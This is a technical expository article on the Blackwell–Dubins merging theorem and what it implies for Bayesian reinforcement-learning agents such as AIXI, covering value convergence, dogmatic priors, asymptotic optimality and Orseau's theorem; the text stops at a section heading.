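# The Blackwell–Dubins merging theorem and what Bayesian universal agents learn

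## The merging theorem and its proof

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is a result in probability theory about when two forecasters with different initial opinions about a process will come to agree. Both watch the same outcomes arrive one by one and revise their opinions by Bayes' rule. If every event that has positive probability for the first forecaster also has positive probability for the second, the first can be certain that they will come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the theorem in 1962 in "Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information" (*Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, volume 33, pages 882–886).

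*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) presents two readings of the theorem, which share the same mathematics. In one, both distributions are people's opinions, and the theorem is about consensus. In the other, one distribution is the process that generates the data and the second belongs to a learner, whose predictions end up accurate.

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives percepts, each consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. A policy gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after a history and an action. Any policy paired with any environment generates a random sequence of actions and percepts, and the theorem applies to such sequences. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does not know which environment it is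 in, so it maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Such an agent uses its forecasts to plan. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that merging is the essential property for general AI, because good decisions require accurate beliefs about the consequences of actions.

### Probability over an infinite future

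Let the data be an infinite sequence x_1, x_2, … of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as heads and tails. A probability distribution over these sequences assigns a probability to each event. An event may concern the first three tosses or, like "the long-run frequency of heads is 1/2", the whole sequence. Let P be the process that generates the data and Q the learner's distribution. P(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x, and these probabilities determine the probabilities of all other events.

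The learner learns by conditioning. After the string x, its probability for an event A becomes

Q(A | x) = Q(A and x) / Q(x).

An event with prior probability zero therefore keeps probability zero, whatever the data. If the event can happen, the learner has made a mistake that no evidence will correct.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. Here d_t is the distance between P's and Q's forecasts after t symbols. It covers all events, including those that no finite amount of data can settle, so requiring d_t to go to zero is demanding. Leike illustrates this with the old puzzle of how anyone could learn that all ravens are black. If non-black ravens have probability zero under P and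 d_t goes to zero, then the learner's probability that no non-black raven will ever appear goes to 1, although at any time the learner has seen only finitely many birds.

P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q (P ≪ Q) if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Dominance is a stronger condition that is often easier to check. It requires that, for some constant c > 0, Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every finite string x. The inequality then extends to all events, so dominance implies absolute continuity. The converse is false, as an example from Leike shows. Suppose the true process P produces a 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears and then behaves like a fair coin, while the learner Q expects a fair coin throughout. On a run of t ones, the ratio Q/P is (3/4)^t, which falls below every positive constant as t grows, so Q does not dominate P. But a 0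 eventually appears with probability 1, and P and Q agree from then on, so P is still absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

The usual way to secure dominance is to use a Bayesian mixture ξ, a weighted average of countably many candidate distributions, each with a positive prior weight. For any candidate, ξ(x) is at least its weight times the probability it assigns to x, so ξ dominates every candidate. In the realizable case, where the true process is one of the candidates, the learner therefore meets the theorem's condition. Solomonoff's prior, the mixture used in AIXI, works this way.

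### The theorem

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if P ≪ Q, then d_t → 0 with P-probability 1.

The theorem requires absolute continuity in only one direction. Q may give positive probability to events that have probability zero under P, and the learner still merges with the truth when P generates the data. But if Q does give positive probability to such an event, it also gives positive probability to data on which the two never merge. For merging to have probability one under both P and Q, each distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

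Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) recounts an objection to the words "with P-probability 1" from the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman, who argued that theorems of this sort show only that Bayesians are certain they will converge, not that they will. The objection has force when P is somebody's opinion. When P is the process that produces the data, the exceptions matter much less, because they are sequences that the process has probability zero of producing.

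### The proof

The proof follows the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. Since P ≪ Q, the Radon–Nikodym theorem supplies a density Z = dP/dQ. This is a non-negative function on infinite sequences, and the Q-average of Z over any event A equals P(A). Its counterpart for finite data is

Z_t = P(x_1…x_t) / Q(x_1…x_t).

Under Q this ratio is a martingale, meaning its expected value after the next symbol equals its present value. It is also the conditional expectation of Z given the first t symbols, so Z_t converges to Z with Q-probability 1 by Lévy's upward theorem. Because P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the convergence also holds with P-probability 1.

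The next step is to write the distance in terms of this ratio. By Bayes' rule, once the data are in, the density of P's forecast relative to Q's is Z/Z_t. The event on which the forecasts differ most is the set of continuations where that density lies below 1, since there Q gives more probability than P at every point. Adding up the shortfall gives

d_t = E_Q[ max(0, 1 − Z/Z_t) | x_1…x_t ].

The formula needs Z_t > 0. That holds with P-probability 1, because P cannot produce a string to which it gives probability zero.

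The quantity inside the expectation, f_t, always lies between 0 and 1. On a sequence where Z > 0, the ratio Z/Z_t tends to 1, so f_t tends to 0. On a sequence where Z = 0, f_t equals 1 as long as Z_t is positive. These sequences have P-probability zero, because P(Z = 0) is the integral of Z with respect to Q over the set where Z = 0.

We still need the limit of d_t, the conditional expectation of f_t, which also averages over continuations where Z = 0. Let f be the limit of f_t (setting f_t to 0 wherever Z_t has hit 0), and let g_m be the supremum of |f_k − f| over all k ≥ m. For t ≥ m, the conditional expectation of |f_t − f| is at most that of g_m. By Lévy's theorem, the conditional expectation of g_m tends to g_m as the data grow, and g_m tends to 0 as m grows. The conditional expectation of f tends to f, also by Lévy's theorem. So d_t tends to f. Since f is 0 wherever Z > 0, and Z > 0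 with P-probability 1, d_t tends to 0 with P-probability 1, which completes the proof.

Another proof, in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, works with |Z − Z_t|, which has no upper bound, so it has to cut Z off at a level M and let M grow. The lecture also shows that the P-average of d_t is half the Q-average of |Z − Z_t|. Merging is therefore as fast as the convergence of the likelihood ratio, for which the theorem gives no rate.

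The distance also does not have to fall at every step. QuantEcon gives a counterexample with five possible worlds. The learner considers them equally likely, but their true probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distance starts at 0.2. The first observation reveals whether the actual world is among the first two or the last three, and the expected distance under the true distribution rises to 0.233. The second observation reveals the actual world, and the distance drops to zero.

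### Two coins

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3. The learner knows that this probability is either 2/3 or 1/3 and gives each value prior probability 1/2. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the odds are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, so the posterior probability of the true value is 16/17. The learner's forecast of heads on the next toss is (16/17)(2/3) + (1/17)(1/3) = 11/17, or about 0.647, compared with the true probability of about 0.667.

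The gap is wider over the whole future. The event "the long-run frequency of heads is 1/3" has probability zero under the true coin and 1/17 under the learner. No event has a larger difference in probability, so d_t = 1/17, or about 0.059. The formula from the proof gives the same value. Z is 2 on sequences with frequency 2/3 and 0 on sequences with frequency 1/3, while Z_t is 32/17. Only the frequency-1/3 sequences contribute to the expectation; each contributes 1, and their total weight is 1/17.

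After h heads and k tails, the learner's distance from the truth is 1/(1 + 2^(h−k)). The lead of heads over tails grows by about one every three tosses, so the distance eventually shrinks exponentially. An unlucky sequence can delay this. After 3 heads and 7 tails, for example, the distance is 16/17.

A second learner, with prior 0.9 on the true bias and 0.1 on the other, sees the same ten tosses. Its posterior odds are 9 × 16 = 144 to 1, so its posterior on the true bias is 144/145. The two learners began 0.4 apart and are now about 0.052 apart, and the second is about 0.007 from the truth.

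The example also shows that one-sided absolute continuity does not make both parties certain of merging. Before any data, the first learner gives probability 1/2 to the coin having bias 1/3. If the coin does have that bias, a rival certain that the bias is 2/3 will never change its forecast, and the distance between the two will approach 1. The rival is therefore certain that they will merge, but the learner gives merging a probability of only 1/2.

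### What the data leave open

Merging applies to forecasts of the data, but not to every belief about where the data come from. Suppose two people receive reports of coin tosses and consider three hypotheses: the coin is fair, the coin always lands heads, or the coin is fair but the reporter passes on only the heads. The first person assigns these hypotheses prior probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and the second assigns them 40, 20 and 40 per cent.

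Now every report is "heads". After ten reports, each person gives the plain fair coin a probability of less than 0.1 per cent. But the other two hypotheses predict the same reports, so no report shifts the odds between them. The odds in favour of the always-heads coin stay forever at 2 to 1 for the first person and 1 to 2 for the second.

This example meets all the theorem's conditions, even though neither person can trust the source. The data are the reports, and both people know for certain what the reports were. Each of them started with probability 0.4 for reports that look like fair tosses and 0.6 for an endless run of heads, so their distributions over report sequences were identical from the start and d_t is zero throughout. They disagree about something outside the events the theorem covers.

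Adding the coin's true nature to the space of events does not produce a counterexample either. As Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the evidence must be complete, meaning that in the limit it settles every event under consideration. Reports that never distinguish a two-headed coin from a selective reporter are not complete evidence about the coin. An agent's evidence can be incomplete in the same way, since it may never learn the results of actions it doesn't take.

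### When the condition fails

Absolute continuity has to hold for events about the entire infinite sequence, so checking it on finite strings is not enough. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin has bias 1/2 and another is certain that it has bias 2/3. Both give positive probability to every finite string, so no finite series of tosses rules out either hypothesis. But the event "the long-run frequency of heads is 1/2" has probability 1 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. Their forecasts of the next toss always differ by 1/6, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1.

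A more open-minded learner can fail the same test. QuantEcon compares a sceptic, who at first expects about 11 per cent heads, with an optimist, who expects about 89 per cent. Each spreads belief smoothly over all biases between 0 and 1. They assign probability zero to the same events, so by the theorem they merge with each other, though slowly. In 80 simulated sequences, each with a bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average distance between them was still 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. But neither merges with a coin whose bias is fixed at, for example, 0.65. A smooth prior gives probability zero to any exact value, so both learners give probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65, while its true probability is 1. Their distance from the truth therefore remains 1 after any number of tosses. Their forecasts of the next few tosses do become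 accurate, which is called weak merging.

A small change in how two forecasters differ can determine whether they merge or stay permanently separated. For independent observations, a theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 gives the boundary, and QuantEcon applies it to normally distributed data. One forecaster expects every observation to have mean 0 and variance 1. The other agrees, except that it expects the m-th observation to have mean c/m. The squared differences between these means have a finite sum, so the forecasters merge. If the means are c/√m instead, the sum is infinite and the distance stays at 1, even though the two forecasts of the next observation grow ever more alike.

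Absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose that every finite string possible under P is also possible under Q, so that the learner can always condition on what happens. Then d_t → 0 with P-probability 1 only if P ≪ Q. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer first observed this in 1994, and Nielsen gives a short proof. If absolute continuity fails, some event A has Q(A) = 0 and P(A) = ε > 0. The learner's probability for A is zero at every stage, while P's conditional probability for A averages ε, so the P-average of d_t is always at least ε. But d_t never exceeds 1, so if it tended to zero with P-probability 1, its P-average would also tend to zero, contradicting the lower bound of ε.

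Absolute continuity can also fail only partly. Any P splits into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part with weight 1 − δ that is concentrated on an event null under Q. Nielsen and Stewart prove that, under the same assumption about finite strings and with complete evidence, the distance tends to 0 with P-probability δ and to 1 with P-probability 1 − δ. Any other limit, or endless oscillation, has probability zero. They call this the Bayesian consensus-or-polarization law. For example, suppose the earlier learner who considers only biases 2/3 and 1/3 faces a coin that has bias 2/3 with probability 0.9 and is fair otherwise. Then δ is 0.9. With probability 0.9 the learner merges with a forecaster who knows this set-up, and with probability 0.1 the distance between them tends to 1.

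Nielsen and Stewart take the law as a reason to distrust the reassurance that Bayesians draw from merging. They argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. On large spaces, no distribution has all others absolutely continuous with respect to it, and some events must get probability zero. Absolute continuity is also a poor measure of how far apart two opinions are. It can hold when one person gives an event probability 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, but it fails when the probabilities are 0.000001 and 0. These points are strong objections to the hope that shared evidence must bring rational people together. They are weaker objections to a learner built as a mixture, which satisfies the condition whenever the true process is among its candidates, though one can still doubt that the true process is among them.

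The proof also depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that any one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference do not require it, and Pomatto and colleagues show that the theorem can fail without it. Two distributions may then agree on the probability of every finite string but differ about infinite sequences. A forecaster who mixes the two is compatible with each, but finite data support both equally, so the forecaster never merges with either.

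In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) drops the assumption about shared null events and lets a sceptic bet against two forecasters at the odds they announce. The sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts converge in total variation or the sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

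## From accurate forecasts to accurate values of one's own policy

An agent helps produce the data it learns from, since each percept may depend on everything the agent has done so far. The merging theorem still applies, because it places no restriction on how the data depend on the past. In chapters 3 and 4 of the thesis, Leike uses it to show that a Bayesian agent comes to estimate correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring.

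### The agent and its value

Write a_t for the action at step t, e_t for the percept that follows, r_t for the reward in that percept and h_<t for the history before step t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and actions and percepts come from finite sets. Multiplying the probabilities from a policy π and an environment ν gives the history distribution:

ν^π(h_<t) = ∏_{k<t} π(a_k | h_<k) · ν(e_k | h_<k a_k).

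A policy π and an environment together determine an ordinary distribution over infinite sequences of action–percept pairs. For the true environment μ, this distribution is μ^π, which serves as P in the theorem.

The agent's own forecast plays the part of Q. It comes from a countable class of candidate environments with positive prior weights w(ν) that sum to 1. Let ν(e_<t ‖ a_<t) be the product of the environment's factors alone, that is, the probability of the percepts with the actions taken as given. The mixture is

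ξ(e_<t ‖ a_<t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e_<t ‖ a_<t).

After the history h_<t, the weight of ν becomes w(ν) · ν(e_<t ‖ a_<t) / ξ(e_<t ‖ a_<t). The policy's action probabilities do not appear in this formula, so only the percepts count as evidence about the environment, not the agent's choice of actions.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward:

V_ν^π(h_<t) = (1/Γ_t) · E_ν^π[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_<t ].

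The discount weights γ_k have a finite sum, and Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + … is the part of that sum remaining at step t. Hutter's (2002) *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* explains that without the division by Γ_t, every policy's future value would tend to zero in every environment, so any two values would converge trivially.

The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight:

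H_t(ε) = min{ k : Γ_{t+k} / Γ_t ≤ ε }.

With geometric discounting at γ_k = 0.99^k, the next 459 steps account for 99 per cent of the remaining discount weight, however old the agent is. With γ_k = 1/k², an agent at time t needs about 99t steps to cover the same share, so it looks further ahead as it ages.

### On-policy value convergence

Suppose the true environment μ is among the candidates. Then for every history

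ξ^π(h_<t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν^π(h_<t) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h_<t),

which is dominance with constant w(μ). Absolute continuity follows, so by the merging theorem the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the entire future, D(ξ^π, μ^π | h_<t), goes to zero with μ^π-probability 1.

It remains to pass from forecasts to values. A value is the expectation of the normalised discounted reward sum, a random quantity X between 0 and 1. The expectation of such a quantity is the average, over all thresholds u between 0 and 1, of the probability that X exceeds u. For each threshold, "X exceeds u" is an event, so ξ^π and μ^π give it probabilities that differ by at most D. The averages cannot differ by more than that either:

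|V_ξ^π(h_<t) − V_μ^π(h_<t)| ≤ D(ξ^π, μ^π | h_<t) → 0, μ^π-almost surely.

This result, called on-policy value convergence, holds for every policy π, including one the agent computes from ξ, and for every discount sequence with a finite sum. But the policy whose value the agent estimates must be the one that generates the history.

Suppose the coin with unknown bias 2/3 or 1/3 pays a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the agent's value for further play is its forecast probability of heads, which is about 0.020 below the true value of 2/3. This error is well within the total variation distance of about 0.059.

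Leike notes that Hutter had already proved a weaker result in a 2005 book. It covered only the Bayesian mixture and established convergence in mean, which requires the expected size of the error to go to zero. This allows large errors to recur forever on a typical history, provided they become rare enough. Almost-sure convergence rules this out, and it also implies convergence in mean here because the error never exceeds 1.

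Leike's version covers any learner that merges strongly, whether or not it is a mixture. One such learner uses the minimum description length principle, adopting the single candidate that minimises the data's code length plus a penalty for the candidate's complexity. The adopted candidate may assign probability zero to something that the true process can do next, and the learner may keep switching candidates forever. Hutter nevertheless proved in 2009 that the method merges strongly with every candidate in a countable class, so its value estimates also converge.

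The agent does not have to know its own policy either. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) considers agents that predict their own actions with a mixture over policies, alongside the mixture over environments. The proof applies the merging theorem once to the uncertainty about the environment and once to the uncertainty about the policy, then adds the two distances. Forecasts still merge with μ^π if both the true environment and the actual policy have positive weight.

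### Weaker forms of merging

Weak merging is enough for an agent with a bounded effective horizon. It requires only that forecasts of any fixed number of next steps converge. Rewards beyond the horizon H_t(ε) add at most ε to any value, so if the horizon never exceeds c steps, the error in value is at most ε plus the distance between the forecasts of the next c steps. Under weak merging, that distance goes to zero, and ε can be as small as we like. The argument fails for weights such as 1/k², because the horizon eventually exceeds any fixed number of steps.

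Laplace's rule is the standard example of a weakly merging learner. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. By the law of large numbers, h/n tends to the coin's true bias, so the forecast does too. The rule therefore merges weakly with every coin.

No single distribution merges strongly with every coin. As the smooth priors showed, a distribution merges strongly with a coin of bias r only if it gives positive prior probability to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly r. These events are mutually exclusive for different values of r, so at most ten of them can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Therefore only countably many can have positive probability, but there are uncountably many biases.

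Almost weak merging is weaker still, requiring the distance between short-range forecasts to go to zero only on average over time. Suppose a process always produces a 1, and a learner assigns a 1 probability 1 except at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it assigns it probability 1/2. The learner does not merge weakly, because its forecast is off by 1/2 infinitely often, but it does merge almost weakly, because the fraction of such steps goes to zero. For an agent with a bounded effective horizon, the error in value then goes to zero on average, although large errors may keep occurring.

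Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proved in 1996 that a learner achieves almost weak merging if, with P-probability 1, the ratio Q/P shrinks more slowly than exponentially. In the example, the ratio halves at each power of ten, so after t steps it is roughly t^(−0.3), which shrinks far more slowly than exponentially.

The speed prior meets this condition for a large class of processes. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2002, and Leike uses a variant by Daniel Filan and colleagues. The prior sums over all programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program that prints a string beginning with x adds 2^(−program length), divided by the time it takes to print x, to the probability of x. If some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence within n² steps, the prior's probability for those symbols is at least a constant times 1/n². More generally,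 the speed prior merges almost weakly with every process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. An agent that uses this prior and has a bounded effective horizon therefore learns the value of its policy on average. The summary of Leike's chapter describes the merging as weak, but the chapter proves only almost weak merging.

### Which sequences produce agreement

"Almost surely" does not specify which sequences are the exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, identify these exceptions for forecasts of the next bit, assuming that P and Q are both computable and both give every finite string positive probability.

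The answer uses Martin-Löf randomness, which makes precise what it means for a sequence to look typical of P. A test is a series of events U_1, U_2, …, where each U_n has P-probability at most 2^(−n). A single program, given n, must be able to list the finite strings that put a sequence in U_n. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every U_n, and it is Martin-Löf random for P if it fails no test. For example, a sequence in which heads have long-run frequency 2/3 is not random for a fair coin.

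The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much P and Q disagree about the next bit. It is the expected value, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability for that bit to Q's. The two distributions must start close together, meaning that the expected value of ln(P(x_1…x_n)/Q(x_1…x_n)) stays below some bound for all n. Dominance with constant c is enough, since it gives the bound ln(1/c).

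The theorem is that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for P exactly when, for every computable Q that starts close to P, the divergences along the sequence have a finite sum. If the sum is finite, the divergences go to zero, and so does the difference between the two forecasts. So if a learner uses a computable mixture that includes P, its next-bit forecasts converge to P's on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Huttegger and colleagues show that the same equivalence holds for forecasts of any fixed number of bits. If the least upper bound on the expected log ratio must also be a computable number, the next-bit theorem holds with Schnorr randomness in place of Martin-Löf randomness. Schnorr random sequences have to pass only tests whose events have computable probabilities.

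### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff's prior M gives a string x the probability that a universal Turing machine, reading fair coin flips as its program, prints something that begins with x. A given 100-bit program has probability 2^(−100), so short programs contribute most. M dominates every computable distribution P with a constant of about 2^(−K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program for P. M therefore merges strongly with every computable process. AIXI's mixture has the same form, except that the programs also read the agent's actions, so AIXI learns the value of its own policy in every computable environment.

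The merging theorem does not apply directly to M, because M is only a semimeasure. M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), since some programs print x and then nothing more. One remedy is to treat "the output has stopped" as a possible outcome and give it the missing probability. M then becomes an ordinary distribution over finite and infinite strings, and the theorem applies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theorem to semimeasures in this way and derives on-policy convergence for universal mixtures from it. Values can still be defined if the agent counts zero reward after the percepts stop. Another remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the next symbol so that they sum to 1 at every step. This never lowers the probability of any string, so the rescaled prior still dominates every computable process.

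M can learn some processes with very few mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program generates a deterministic sequence, and a learner always predicts the symbol to which M assigns the highest probability. When the prediction is wrong, M gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability M assigns to the data so far. That probability never falls below 2^(−100), the weight of the program, so the learner makes at most 100 errors over the whole infinite sequence. This bound depends on the choice of universal machine, since another machine may need a much longer program for the same sequence.

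For a binary sequence drawn from P, Leike bounds the expected number of errors beyond those of a predictor who knows P. If P's probability for the next bit always differs from 1/2 by at least δ, the excess is at most K(P) · ln 2 / δ, however long the sequence runs. For K(P) = 100 and δ = 1/6, this is about 416 errors.

A learner that makes few prediction errors can still misjudge values, though. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, but the learner is convinced that the probability is 1/4. It will make no more errors than someone who knows the true probability, because both will always predict tails. But it will always undervalue a bet on heads.

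The learner's confidence can also grow extremely slowly. At step t of the deterministic sequence, M still assigns some probability to the sequence departing from its program at that step. Specifying the departure takes about K(t) more bits, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. The learner's doubt about the next symbol is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(t)). This bound is tiny for most t, but a huge round number such as 10^(10^10) has a very short description, and at such steps the doubt rises again. For any computable function that decreases to zero, the doubt exceeds that function infinitely often.

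Doubt about the whole future shrinks more slowly, because it includes every later point of departure. It eventually stays above any given computable rate that decreases to zero, so the merging theorem, which gives no rate of convergence, could not be given a computable one here. Leike states this stronger bound for doubt about the next symbol, but it cannot hold there. Those doubts add up to at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69, over all steps, while doubts that shrank so slowly would have an infinite sum.

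M also fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences, and Huttegger and colleagues report that nobody has characterised the sequences on which it does converge. Their theorem does not cover M, because M is not computable.

M may still learn something about processes that are not computable. Let P be a coin whose bias r no program can compute. If M merged strongly with P, then after some finite history its forecasts of the whole future would be within, say, 1/4 of the truth. A program could then compute r to any accuracy by searching for the frequency of heads that M's forecasts favor in a long run of further tosses, which contradicts the choice of r. So P is not absolutely continuous with respect to M. The thesis states this relation the wrong way round. But M dominates every coin with a rational bias, and some of these biases are arbitrarily close to r, so M/P shrinks more slowly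 than exponentially and M merges almost weakly with P.

### What the agent does not learn

On-policy convergence can leave an agent permanently mistaken about an action it never takes. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Action A gives a reward of 1/2 every time until the agent first uses B. From that first use on, the reward is either 1 forever or 0 forever, whatever the agent does. The agent assigns prior probability 0.3 to the reward being 1 and 0.7 to it being 0.

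The agent always takes A. It values trying B at 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3, which is less than the 1/2 it gets from A. Delaying B does not help, because any plan that includes B replaces some rewards of 1/2 with an expected 0.3.

Both candidate environments predict the same percepts under this policy, with a reward of 1/2 at every step. The agent's forecasts are therefore correct from the start, the total variation distance is always zero, and the agent correctly values its policy at 1/2. But each reward has probability 1 under both candidates, so the posterior stays at its prior value of 0.3.

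If B was the good choice, the agent could have had a value of 1, but it loses 1/2 at every step. Its estimate for B stays at 0.3, so its error stays at 0.7. The convergence result applies to the policy of trying B, but only on histories that policy generates. If the prior for the good outcome had been 0.6, the agent would have tried B immediately and learned from a single reward whether B was good.

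## Why accurate values do not make an agent optimal

In the two-action example, the agent failed to act optimally despite its accurate values, but would have succeeded with a more optimistic prior. However, no prior ensures that a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its mixture ξ, learns to act optimally in every computable environment. Agents that do learn this have to keep exploring, which has its own drawbacks and dangers.

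### Asymptotic optimality

Write V_μ*(h_<t) for the best value that any policy can attain in the true environment μ after the history h_<t. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

V_μ*(h_<t) − V_μ^π(h_<t) → 0

on the histories that π itself generates in μ. Both values start from the current history, so an agent that has ruined its prospects only has to make the best of what remains.

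*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes strong and weak asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's policy to go to zero almost surely. The weak version requires this only of the average gap over the first t steps. A third version, optimality in mean, requires the expected gap to go to zero. Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

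Suppose one slot-machine arm always pays 1, another always pays 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is asymptotically optimal only on average, because it loses at least 0.1 in value each time. An agent that pulls the bad arm with probability 1/t at step t also makes infinitely many mistakes, but it is strongly asymptotically optimal because its expected loss vanishes. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so randomness is essential in a class that large.

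### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how to construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. Leike's thesis gives a slightly more general version. The construction starts with a computable deterministic policy π, a mixture ξ over AIXI's class with weights w(ν), and a small ε > 0.

First, we give every environment ν a twin ρ_ν that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent's actions agree with π. From the first deviation on, its reward is always 0. Since π is computable, AIXI's class already contains all the twins.

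Next, shift most of the weight to them. Let ρ be the mixture of the twins, with weight w(ν) on ρ_ν, and set

ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ.

Every environment keeps at least ε times its old weight, so ξ′ rules nothing out and the merging theorem still applies.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Each environment and its twin have given the same probability to every percept, so the posterior weights of ξ and ρ are still ε and 1 − ε. Continuing with π is worth V_ξ^π under both, while deviating is worth at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε. The agent therefore keeps following π whenever V_ξ^π exceeds ε, and the data it gathers by doing so never distinguish an environment from its twin.

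For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a computable sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a small enough ε, AIXI follows π and earns 1/3 per step on average, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. Its estimate of its own value still converges to the truth.

This prior is contrived, but it is hard to exclude on principle. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, and Leike calculates that the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to simulate the original one, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In pure prediction, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors on a deterministic sequence, because the data arrive whatever the learner believes, but an agent's beliefs can prevent it from ever collecting the data that would correct them.

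### AIXI's claims to optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average initial value over all environments, with weights given by a prior:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν^π.

This sum equals V_ξ^π at the start of the agent's life, so AIXI has the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. If the test uses a different prior, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible. For example, the test's prior could put weight 1 − ε on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Even if the test stays fixed, giving AIXI a dogmatic prior can bring its score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

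Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart. Suppose a policy σ dominates π. Let h be a shortest history after which they differ, and let α be an action that π then takes with higher probability than σ. Some environment replays the percepts of h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent has matched the actions in h and now takes α, and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment, π does better than σ, which contradicts dominance. A finite table describes the environment, so it is computable even if π is not.

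Leike concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior.

### Orseau's theorem

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. He showed that in any class containing all computable environments, every Bayes-optimal agent that gives each of them positive weight has a value that stays 1/2 below the best possible forever in at least one of them.

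The proof uses on-policy value convergence to show that the agent is not optimal. Let μ be an environment in which action β gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action α, taken at step t, leads into a corridor that gives no reward for H_t(1/t) steps and then returns the agent to the start. The corridor takes up all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight, so the optimal policy always takes β and has value 1/2.

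Suppose the agent takes α infinitely often in μ. At each such step its true value is at most 1/t. Its own estimate, V_ξ*, converges to its true value, so at those steps the estimate eventually falls below w(μ)/2. But value is linear in the environment, which means that V_ξ^π is the average of the values V_ν^π, weighted by the posterior. Applying this to the best policy for μ, written π_μ*, gives

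V_ξ*(h) ≥ V_ξ^(π_μ*)(h) ≥ w(μ | h) · V_μ*(h) ≥ w(μ)/2.

The second inequality drops the other environments' contributions, which are never negative. The third holds because μ is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight. This contradicts the earlier bound, so the agent takes α only finitely often. (Leike cites a convexity bound for this step, but that bound limits V_ξ* from above and cannot supply a lower limit.)

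A second environment could be identical except that taking α again after the agent's last use of it would lead to reward 1 forever. The agent's percepts would be the same in both environments, so it would keep taking β and earn 1/2 when it could earn 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with numbers. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the second action never paying and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, with a discount factor of 0.9. At step 0, trying the second action once is worth

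0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats 0.5. Suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that it will never pay is now 102/103, so another try is worth at most (102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. The agent never tries again, even if the action starts to pay at step 150.

### When a Bayesian agent succeeds
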